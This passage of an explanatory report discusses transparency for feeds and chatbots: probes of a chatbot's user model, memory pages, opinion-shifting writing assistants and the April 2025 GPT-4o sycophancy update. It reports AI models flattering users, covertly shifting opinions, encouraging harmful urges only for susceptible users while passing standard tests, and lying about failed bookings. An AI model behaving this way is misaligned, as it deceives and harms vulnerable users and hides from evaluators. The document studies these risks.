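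Vetted researchers must publish their results, but Article 40 doesn't require the platform to show them to the people concerned. Article 35 comes closer, because its list of ways to reduce systemic risks includes raising awareness and changing the interface to give users more information. TikTok could, for example, tell someone who has watched several videos about loneliness how quickly such videos took over the feeds of people who started the same way. A randomised test could then check whether the message helped or merely held people's attention for longer.

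### Reasons for keeping group data private

Group data can expose individuals. Suppose an app tells a man that 12 of the 50 people most like him watched a video about gambling debts. The next day, the figures are 13 of 51. If he knows a colleague has just joined the group, he can guess what the colleague watched. Platforms can make this harder by using large groups, rounding the numbers and updating them rarely. The DSA already requires the advert archive to give audience totals without personal data, so lawmakers evidently think platforms can publish group data and still protect privacy.

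Even with rounded numbers, a message such as "People with records like yours often watch videos about depression" reveals something about the viewer to anyone looking over their shoulder, however large the group is. An app could leave sensitive topics out of such messages, or show them only when the viewer asks.

Luria reports that platforms also fear spammers and trolls would use the information to push their own posts up the rankings. The fear is reasonable for some displays. A counter reading "14 ratings so far, about 15 needed" would encourage readers campaigning for a neglected author, but it would be just as useful to somebody with 15 fake accounts. A chart of how feeds changed over the past year carries less risk, because it doesn't show a spammer what to do next. X has published code for its recommender, so at least one company thinks it can reveal a good deal about its ranking and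 still cope with manipulation.

The last objection is that details of a recommender are trade secrets. Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if sharing the data would seriously compromise confidential information. It must do so within 15 days and suggest other data that would serve the same purpose, and the regulator then decides. A similar rule could work for displays to users. A company that didn't want to reveal how it groups its users could still report how much more varied their feeds were a year ago. Luria accepts that companies' concerns have some merit, but thinks they could disclose much more than the little they do now without causing harm.

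## Showing chatbot users the system's picture of them

A feed ranks items that already exist, so a company can list the ones it left out. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no such list to compare it with. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary can't tell whether the chatbot would have suggested a better hotel to someone else who asked the same question. But researchers and developers can show people the user model, which is whatever the system has stored or inferred about them.

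### Three ways of adapting to one person

The simplest adaptation happens within a conversation. A language model bases each answer on the conversation so far, so a user who mentions a nut allergy should get recipes without nuts ten messages later. The user can scroll up and find the sentence that led to the change.

Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. A user who mentions an allergy may have forgotten doing so when it affects a recipe three months later, but the developer can display the stored note and let the user delete it.

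An assistant can also adapt to traits that the user never stated. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes users who mention a Kwanzaa celebration, write "no cap" (slang for "no lie") or ask about playground games. The model may adjust its recommendations to the ethnicity or age that people associate with such cues, without telling the user. The system has no written note of this inference to display, because the inference exists only as numbers inside the model while it processes the conversation.

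### Reading a user model from inside a chatbot

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display of a chatbot's unstated inferences about its user. They looked for estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot model from Meta.

Each layer of the model represents the conversation so far as a list of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

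confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Each category, such as "adolescent" or "adult", has its own probe. If the internal state had three numbers instead of 5,120, a state of (1.0, 2.0, −0.5) and probe weights of (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) would give a total of 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.1 = 2.0, which converts to a confidence of 0.88.

To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with people whose traits they knew. They couldn't find a suitable collection, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of each kind. At the end of each one, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the chatbot's internal state at the last word. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

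A probe can detect information in a model that has no effect on the model's answers. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes and added a multiple of their weights to the model's internal state as it wrote, which shifted its estimate of the user. They tested this on 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Another language model, GPT-4, then compared the answers for contrasting users and matched them to the right trait in 93% to 100% of cases. In one test, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

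The finished dashboard, TalkTuner, appears beside the chat. All four traits start as "unknown" and update during the conversation. For each trait, the dashboard shows the most likely category and a confidence percentage. Users can pin a category at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot rewrite its answer.

### What 19 people made of their own readings

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to get advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a friend's birthday party. Each person did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with the readings visible, and one with both the readings and the controls.

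Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a user model and that it was so accurate. Seven felt that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and one said, "It makes me analyze how I was speaking." Five were uncomfortable seeing the inferences, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants rated their desire to see the user model 6.1 out of 7 on average.

After six turns, the probes' readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. But all 19 participants had a degree, nearly all were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a display that called everybody a college-educated adult woman would have scored at least 82%. The probes had no information about who was in the study, so the 78% has some value, but it is weak evidence that they could tell one participant from another. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70%) than for women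 (59%).

Wrong readings were useful too, because they could explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man, who had said nothing about his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model was treating him as a woman.

The controls revealed more, as nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing a trait in the chatbot's picture of them. A man planning ten days in the Maldives got an eight-day trip after he set his socioeconomic status lower. Three people got longer or more detailed answers when they set gender to male. One woman asked the chatbot, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?"

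These experiments with the controls may exaggerate the bias in ordinary conversations, because fixing a trait at a set value changes the model's internal state more than a few hints from a user might. The method also depends on the model representing each trait separately. If the model links wealth with age, lowering one may also change the other.

Ten participants also said they trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was correct. But a chatbot can know that someone is a 30-year-old woman and still plan a bad trip. The study collected questionnaires and remarks, which can show that people felt better informed. Finding out whether they actually were would have required a prediction task, such as asking them how the itinerary would change if the user mentioned a night shift or a nanny.

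### Stereotypes in the readings, and a month with a chatbot called Day

Because the probes were trained on conversations with role-played users, they may partly have learned stereotypes. If the "men" in those conversations talked about cars, the probes could label a woman who asks about cars as "male". *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) raises this concern about Chen and colleagues' training data. It describes probes trained on controlled introductions in which the user either states a trait or reveals nothing about it. These probes show that stereotyped content does shift a model's hidden picture of the user, and researchers can use them to push that picture back towards "no information".

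The 2026 study of implicit personalization also suppressed the internal signal behind the adaptation. This worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally made the stereotyping worse. A company could therefore remove some unwanted adaptation without asking users to monitor a dashboard. But the man who got dresses would have welcomed a stereotypical answer for his real gender, so an automatic fix won't suit everyone.

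In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that followed conversational goals they didn't know about. The researchers then interviewed them and gradually revealed Day's profile of each person, its instructions and its goal for each conversation. Some people felt empowered, while others became disenchanted after seeing the "puppet strings".

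Participants also looked at other people's chats with Day, which helped them notice that Day matched each person's tone. Someone who jokes with a chatbot and gets jokes back may think humour is part of its personality until they see it reply solemnly to someone else.

Showing users more detail doesn't always help them. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) studied a shopping chatbot that listed the requirements it had inferred and explained how it ranked products. The chatbot's most severe usability problem was the "Why this ranking?" explanation. The paper recommends letting people confirm or correct the inferred requirements and giving them sliders that update the results immediately.

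### What current assistants show in their memory settings

Commercial assistants now have memory displays, which show stored information rather than readings from inside the model. In June 2026, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users from a list of saved memories to a summary that the software writes and updates automatically (Thurrott, 2026). OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can correct the summary, tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, or delete what the summary shows and turn memory off. An answer may also have a "Sources" list of the past chats, files or emails that contributed to it.

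OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out details and that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. To delete information, a user has to remove the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copy, such as a file.

Users can review and edit what Claude has saved, or turn memory off, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. They can also pause memory or erase it completely, as Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* describes, and each project has a separate memory. When Google introduced learning from past chats in Gemini, the feature was on by default. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* explains how to turn it off and delete conversations.

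People need to look at these pages because they didn't write most of what is on them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved from conversations with users who donated their records. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers found these requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few with unusual wording. About half (52%) of the memories contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making big career decisions. Most memories (84%) were based directly on what the user had said.

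Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested how much the memory pages leave out. They invented people with 83 personal attributes, such as a job, a diet and an illness, and mentioned these in ordinary requests to five assistants. Then they checked each memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered, and asked about every attribute separately. They gave many attributes unusual values so that the assistants would be unlikely to guess them.

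| Assistant | Attributes on the memory page | In reply to a general question | In reply to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

On average, specific questions uncovered 21 percentage points more than the memory page. Asking generally what the assistant remembers revealed less than the page did for both ChatGPT and Claude, so it isn't a reliable substitute. All five assistants also revealed some information in at least one test after the researchers had deleted everything they could. The tests covered only two invented people and took place in June and July 2026, when ChatGPT's new summary was still rolling out, so the exact figures may already be out of date.

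Even a complete memory page wouldn't show whether the assistant's answers have changed what a person thinks, because it records only what that person told the assistant.

### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. They could accept the suggestions word by word with the tab key.

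Each assistant made people about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who wrote with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. The positive assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the negative one by 0.19, which are small effects from one short task. Haste explains only part of the change in people's writing, because those who spent four to six minutes on their posts also wrote differently.

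Few people noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended side. Only 10% of the people who already agreed with their assistant noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

It is less clear how many people failed to notice the effect on themselves. About a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who didn't, said it had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that most people were unaware of its influence. But some who denied being influenced may have been right. If ten people in every hundred switched to "good" and the other 90 kept their opinions, the share saying "good" would rise from 35% to 45%. We can tell from the group figures that the assistant changed some people's opinions, but we can't tell which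 people changed their minds.

Better evidence of lost awareness comes from a question the researchers asked at the end, about what people had believed before they started writing. Random assignment should have made the groups' answers roughly equal, but the assistants shifted them by 14% of a standard deviation. People's memories of their old opinions had apparently shifted toward their new ones, as happened with the students who read about spanking. Anyone who compared their remembered opinion with their current one would have missed much of the change.

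Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues dealt with this in their experiments on biased writing assistants by not relying on memory. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the opinions of people who wrote without it didn't change.

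In the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions, so rejecting them may not be enough to prevent it. The experiments measured only short-term effects, and nobody yet knows whether the change lasts for months or grows with repeated use.

### Why a warning may work in one task and fail in another

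Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings failed whether people read them before or after writing, but warnings have worked elsewhere. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people judged from the colour of cells whether a tissue sample came from a patient with a disease. Most of them judged 60 samples with advice from a biased AI and then 25 alone. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they picked up.

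People in that task could check the advice by looking at the cells, so the warning gave them a reason to look. A person deciding whether the death penalty is right has nothing comparable to check. A warned writer may also find a suggestion reasonable and conclude that the warning didn't apply to it.

Warnings can also reduce a chatbot's influence when it argues openly, even if its arguments are good. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when the researchers had told people it was politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so the warning probably left some people with a mistaken belief they would otherwise have dropped.

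Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need help while the suggestions are on the screen. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a display that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion. In a small think-aloud study, participants used it to decide when to rephrase and how much they wanted the AI to shape their text. The indicators measure similarity in wording, structure and sentiment, so a person could rephrase every sentence and still adopt the assistant's opinion.

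A more direct approach would be to record people's opinions before they write and later show them the record, along with the change in a comparison group. The message might read, "Three weeks ago you chose 2 out of 5, and today you chose 3. People who wrote without suggestions stayed the same on average." This would combine a person's own history with aggregate data and wouldn't depend on memory. Like any group comparison, it would be better evidence about the assistant than about the reader. People might also stick to their recorded answer to look consistent, which is why Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand.

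### Why a user model can't show other users' influence

Suppose a company releases two versions of a chatbot a month apart. A woman asks both for weekend ideas, and a dashboard shows the chatbot's guess about her gender as "female, 80%" each time. The old version suggests hiking and the new one suggests yoga. The guess can't explain the difference, because it was the same both times. The company changed the model between releases, perhaps by training it on feedback from many other users.

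Chen and colleagues' probes measure the internal state that one conversation produces, so they can help a person recognise that their own words affect the answers. But the model's link between "female" and "yoga" comes from training, and the dashboard doesn't show whose writing or ratings created it.

The controls can seem to show users how they compare with other people. One participant became absorbed in seeing what other people's answers would look like. But when she used the controls to change her gender or income, she saw how the chatbot would treat an imagined person, which reveals more about its stereotypes than about its other users. The participants who read each other's chats with Day saw real people's conversations, but they could learn only how one chatbot adapted to each of them, not whether one person's chats had changed another's.

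ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources list also contain only the user's own information, even though the user's chats can affect other people's assistants. People can learn about this effect from the name of a setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which lets OpenAI use chats and remembered information to improve its models when it is on.

The display in *Neural Transparency* (2025) comes a little closer, because it shows the chatbot's traits instead of the user's. People designing a companion chatbot see predictions of its behaviour, based on the model's internal activity, before they start talking to it. If a company published these predictions for each new version of its assistant, users could see whether it had become more flattering towards everyone, but they still couldn't see whose feedback had caused the change.

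## Assistants trained on everyone's feedback: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Ratings from users had helped to shape the update, which changed the answers everyone got. Within two days, users were complaining that the model praised whatever they said. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI later explained much of what had happened.

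### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

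A calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether a café serving soggy cereal is a good business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The developer has only changed a weight, but training now pushes the model towards flattery. (A real user did ask about a soggy cereal café, as a joke, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.)

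Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version and compared it with the old one. These users liked the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking. But OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update on the basis of the A/B test results.

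The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night, after seeing how the updated model behaved, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's two explanations differ a little in emphasis. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it said that user feedback had "likely" amplified a shift that the other changes may have contributed to. OpenAI gave no figures in either explanation, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

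### Who noticed, and what they noticed

Users who complained could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used a few days earlier. This made the change in its answers easy to see, but they couldn't identify the cause from the comparison. OpenAI's release notes had said little about what was different, and the company explained the new feedback signal only after withdrawing the update.

Few people seem to connect ChatGPT's flattery with user feedback on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined how users discuss the flattery, and found that they named training on human feedback as the main cause in only about 0.05% of the discussion. Many thought OpenAI had made the chatbot flattering to keep them using it, though some thought users had collectively shaped it. People complaining about a chatbot have little reason to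 explain how it learned, so more of them may know about the role of feedback than mention it.

A slower change would have been harder to spot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. These included the late March version, which OpenAI restored and kept in use. In March, people had emailed Altman and other executives, without complaint, to say they felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

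Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Cases gathered by reporters can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway, or which update contributed to them, but they are a reason for a company not to treat users' enthusiasm as proof that a new version is safe.

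### One model for everybody

Pooled training means updating one shared model with feedback from many users, so each person's ratings affect everyone. A user who gives every flattering answer a thumbs-down may still get flattery, because the next version of the model also depends on what other people liked. On a personalised feed, by contrast, someone who skips every cooking video soon sees fewer of them.

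If a developer trains on a million ratings, one person's rating changes the overall approval rate by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and that person will never see a result. The ratings also shape the model for people who never rate a response, and OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 500 million. So the lesson people learn from feeds, that "I get more of what I click on", is a poor guide to how ratings affect ChatGPT. Custom instructions and stored memories can adapt ChatGPT to one person, but everyone shares the underlying model.

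*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes the method in more detail at another deployed chatbot, whose users could react to an answer with "Love". The researchers trained a second model to predict the chance of that reaction and used the prediction as a reward. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores correlated very closely (0.95) with the actual change in Love reactions, so the company could estimate before releasing a version whether it would get more of them. The researchers add that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to model. Reactions to single answers are easy to learn from, which helps to explain why developers use them even though people may later regret what they loved.

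*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) raises a serious objection to blaming users' ratings for sycophancy. It tracked sycophancy through every saved version of several models whose developers had published the whole training process. Sycophancy appeared mainly in the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, and in the next, when it imitates example answers chosen by the developer. Training on people's preferences came later and was not the main source. The paper argues that the usual explanation shifts responsibility from developers, who gain from higher engagement, to users, who are more likely to be harmed.

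Both findings can be true, because a model may already be inclined to flatter before feedback training, and feedback may then strengthen that tendency. OpenAI was also explaining a difference between two versions of the same product, and a new signal can cause such a difference even if most of the flattery was there before. But the objection means that a chatbot's sycophancy alone is not evidence of a feedback loop with its users.

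### An average that hides 200 people

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are vulnerable, for instance because they are losing touch with reality. With the old version, 80% of each group approve of its answers. The new version treats most people exactly as before but tells the vulnerable users that their delusions are true, and all 200 approve.

| | Approve of old version | Approve of new version |
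|---|---|---|
| 9,800 other users | 7,840 (80%) | 7,840 (80%) |
| 200 vulnerable users | 160 (80%) | 200 (100%) |
| Everyone | 8,000 (80%) | 8,040 (80.4%) |

In an A/B test with 10,000 people on each version, chance alone often produces a difference of about 0.6 points, so people would either miss a rise of 0.4 or take it for good news. Among the 200, the rise is 20 points, and chance would usually account for only about four. Separating the groups makes the change obvious, but somebody would still have to realise that this rise in approval was a bad sign.

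Real groups of this kind may be smaller. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 560,000 people worldwide, but only about seven in a test group of 10,000. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the number at risk could be much larger, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

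The example assumes that a shared model can treat 200 people differently from the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that a model can learn to do this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small chatbot model from Meta that had already had safety training and used other language models to simulate its users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated its answers, and the researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

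In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Some users, whose background information described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged the urge. Other users were independent and gave more sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges and to give everyone else proper advice.

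Because a language model adapts to the conversation so far, training on pooled ratings can lead it to answer people differently depending on how they write. Nobody had built a separate model for susceptible users. A person who got good advice would have had no reason to suspect that others were getting something else.

Standard tests didn't detect the harmful behaviour either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful answers. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

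The researchers also had another model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but not with a booking assistant that had learned to tell people their failed bookings had gone through. With the veto, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

The simulated users are the main weakness of this work. The researchers decided which users were susceptible and how they would rate, and real people may be less consistent. The cue was also blatant, though Williams and colleagues got similar results when the background information didn't mention gullibility. The experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but they don't show how often this happens.

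### What happy ratings look like in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study led from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, or if the person hands over moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Distorted beliefs were the most common kind, and severe cases of them turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these cases, the chatbot confirmed people's beliefs that they were prophets or victims of organised stalking.

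The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when a person appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's instructions and showed signs of regret, for example after sending an ex-partner a message it had written.

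So people seem to give a thumbs-down when they recognise that a conversation has harmed them, but may rate it well when they don't notice the harm. A developer who trains on these ratings would correct the harm people notice and could reward the harm they miss. The evidence is limited because people choose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply.

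The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. This could be a loop in which people grew more dependent as the model grew more accommodating, but Sharma and colleagues list several other possibilities. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the model made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have used the feedback buttons to report them, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. New versions of Claude came out at about the same time, but the rise was gradual, so a release can't fully explain it.

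### Could a whole society end up agreeing with itself?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a loop that could affect everyone's beliefs. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a certain diet works. The developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and its answers about the diet are a little more confident. She takes them as an independent second opinion, although they partly reflect her own. She becomes surer and says so in later conversations, and the developer trains on those too.

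Their mathematical model has one chatbot and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Everybody keeps getting honest but imprecise evidence about it. The chatbot gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Beliefs fail to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, new evidence eventually outweighs the double counting. Above it, confidence from the double counting grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group converges on a false answer. With 100 people, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to exceed the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition.

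The condition is weak only if the chatbot gives each person the same weight however many people there are. If it instead averages its users, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, and beliefs lock in only if people trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust per person tends to shrink as groups grow. Whether the condition is weak in practice therefore depends on how a commercial model weighs millions of people's opinions, which the paper doesn't measure.

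They also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents discussed subjects such as population decline. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", another language model that had summarised all their opinions. On all four subjects, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that such a loop can work through ordinary language. But the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and people have other sources.

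Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. A program picked out the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together. The researchers counted diversity as high when two concepts drawn at random were far apart in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

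If a loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downwards on the days when the site switched to a newer version. By their main measure, it did at all three switches, but for the third, four of their six measures gave no statistically significant result. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were significant.

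Even a clear drop could have another cause. If a new version answers political questions more cautiously, people may stop asking them. Their messages would become less varied straight away, even if nobody had changed their mind and the developer hadn't trained on users' conversations. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies could find out by randomising which version people get.

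A society-wide loop is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is thin. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) supports half of it, finding that language models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models give similar answers. People who compare two chatbots may therefore mistake agreement between them for independent confirmation. Evidence for the other half would have to show that people adopt these answers and that later models learn from them as a result.

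### What the public reports count

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that AI companies hold most of the data that could settle this question. The companies have begun to publish summaries of that data.

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to summarise conversations without staff reading them. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a language model extracts one feature from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The tool then groups similar conversations and summarises each group. It removes groups with too few users or conversations (fewer than 50, for instance), and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. The minimum size protects users' privacy, but it can also hide a small group. If 300 people in a sample have the same dangerous kind of conversation about ten different subjects, and the tool groups them by subject,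 each group has 30 members and the tool removes all ten.

One of the more useful reports, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found sycophantic answers in 9% of conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Someone who saw only the overall figure would badly underestimate the problem in conversations about spirituality. Anthropic used what it learned about relationship conversations to create training examples, and in a stress test the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often on that subject. But Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from those examples, because much else changed between the models. It also says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

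Anthropic's Economic Index mostly covers the tasks people use Claude for. The March 2026 edition compared newer users with people who had used Claude for at least six months. The longer-term users succeeded more often, even on similar tasks, according to PPC Land. They may have learned from experience, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before six months.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study that sorted 1.5 million conversations by purpose, such as writing or seeking information. The study can show that people now ask for different things, but the change could come from the model, new kinds of users or outside events.

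A newer series, OpenAI Signals, follows some accounts from the day they open. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), the same users sent 50% more messages per day after six months than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The report has no comparison group and doesn't relate the increase to any version of the model. People could be finding ChatGPT more useful, or it could be prompting them to keep talking. The data also exclude users under 18. Anyone can download and reuse them as *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), but outsiders can only analyse what OpenAI chose to count.

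*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) comes closer to linking users' behaviour with a particular model, using 138,000 donated conversations. After the release of GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which someone followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. People may have become much more willing to follow suggestions, but they may also have received more of them, since a chatbot that ends every answer with an offer to do more gives people more suggestions to follow. As with clicks on a feed, the number accepted is hard to interpret without knowing how many were shown.

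### What a useful report would contain

To reveal a loop, a report would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who had a different model. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, shows why the comparison matters. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and told it more about themselves. Closeness grew in every group, so without a comparison the growth could have been mistaken for an effect of personalisation.

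OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 gave it a comparison group, but the company looked at ratings, preferences and use, which were the wrong measures because flattery can raise all of them. It could have kept a random few per cent of users on the old version for six months and then asked both groups the same questions, such as how sure they were of a recent decision and whether they had talked it over with anyone else.

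The report would need to break down the results by subject and by signs of vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues' software found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, so a sample of a million would contain over 3,000 such conversations, which is plenty for a comparison. Approval alone would be no use for these users, as the 200 in the example show, so the report would also need a measure that doesn't depend on whether they liked the answer, such as how often the chatbot confirmed a false belief.

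A developer could train the same release twice, with and without the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and put the same questions to both versions. The differences in their answers would show how the ratings had changed the model's behaviour. Training a second version would cost money, but OpenAI says it already tests many adjustments separately before combining them.

Existing reports have some of these features.

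| Report | Results by subgroup | Same people over time | Comparison group | Effect of feedback on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Signals, June 2026 | By region and language, for adoption | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | By subject | No | No | Describes new training examples, but not the effect of ratings |
| Sharma and colleagues | By subject and kind of risk | No | No | No, but shows which conversations people rated highly |

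A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a better model for the comparison. It combined data from ChatGPT with a month-long experiment on 981 people. The MIT Media Lab explains that platform data show what people do by choice, while the experiment can isolate causes. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes, but this was only a correlation, and lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more.

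The company could summarise all this for ordinary users in a short notice with each release. With invented figures, the notice for the April update might have read: "We trained this version partly on your thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings made it agree with a bad plan 30% of the time, up from 20%. In conversations about spiritual experiences, it does so 55% of the time. People who used it for three months asked friends for advice less often than people we kept on the old version." Readers would learn that other people's ratings had changed their chatbot, and what to watch for in their own conversations.

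Reports on small groups carry a privacy risk. *CLIOPATRA* is a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, so companies can't simply lower the minimum group size. But a notice like this needs only a few broad categories chosen in advance. The 300 people whose conversations disappeared when the tool sorted them into ten subjects would easily be enough to report as one group.
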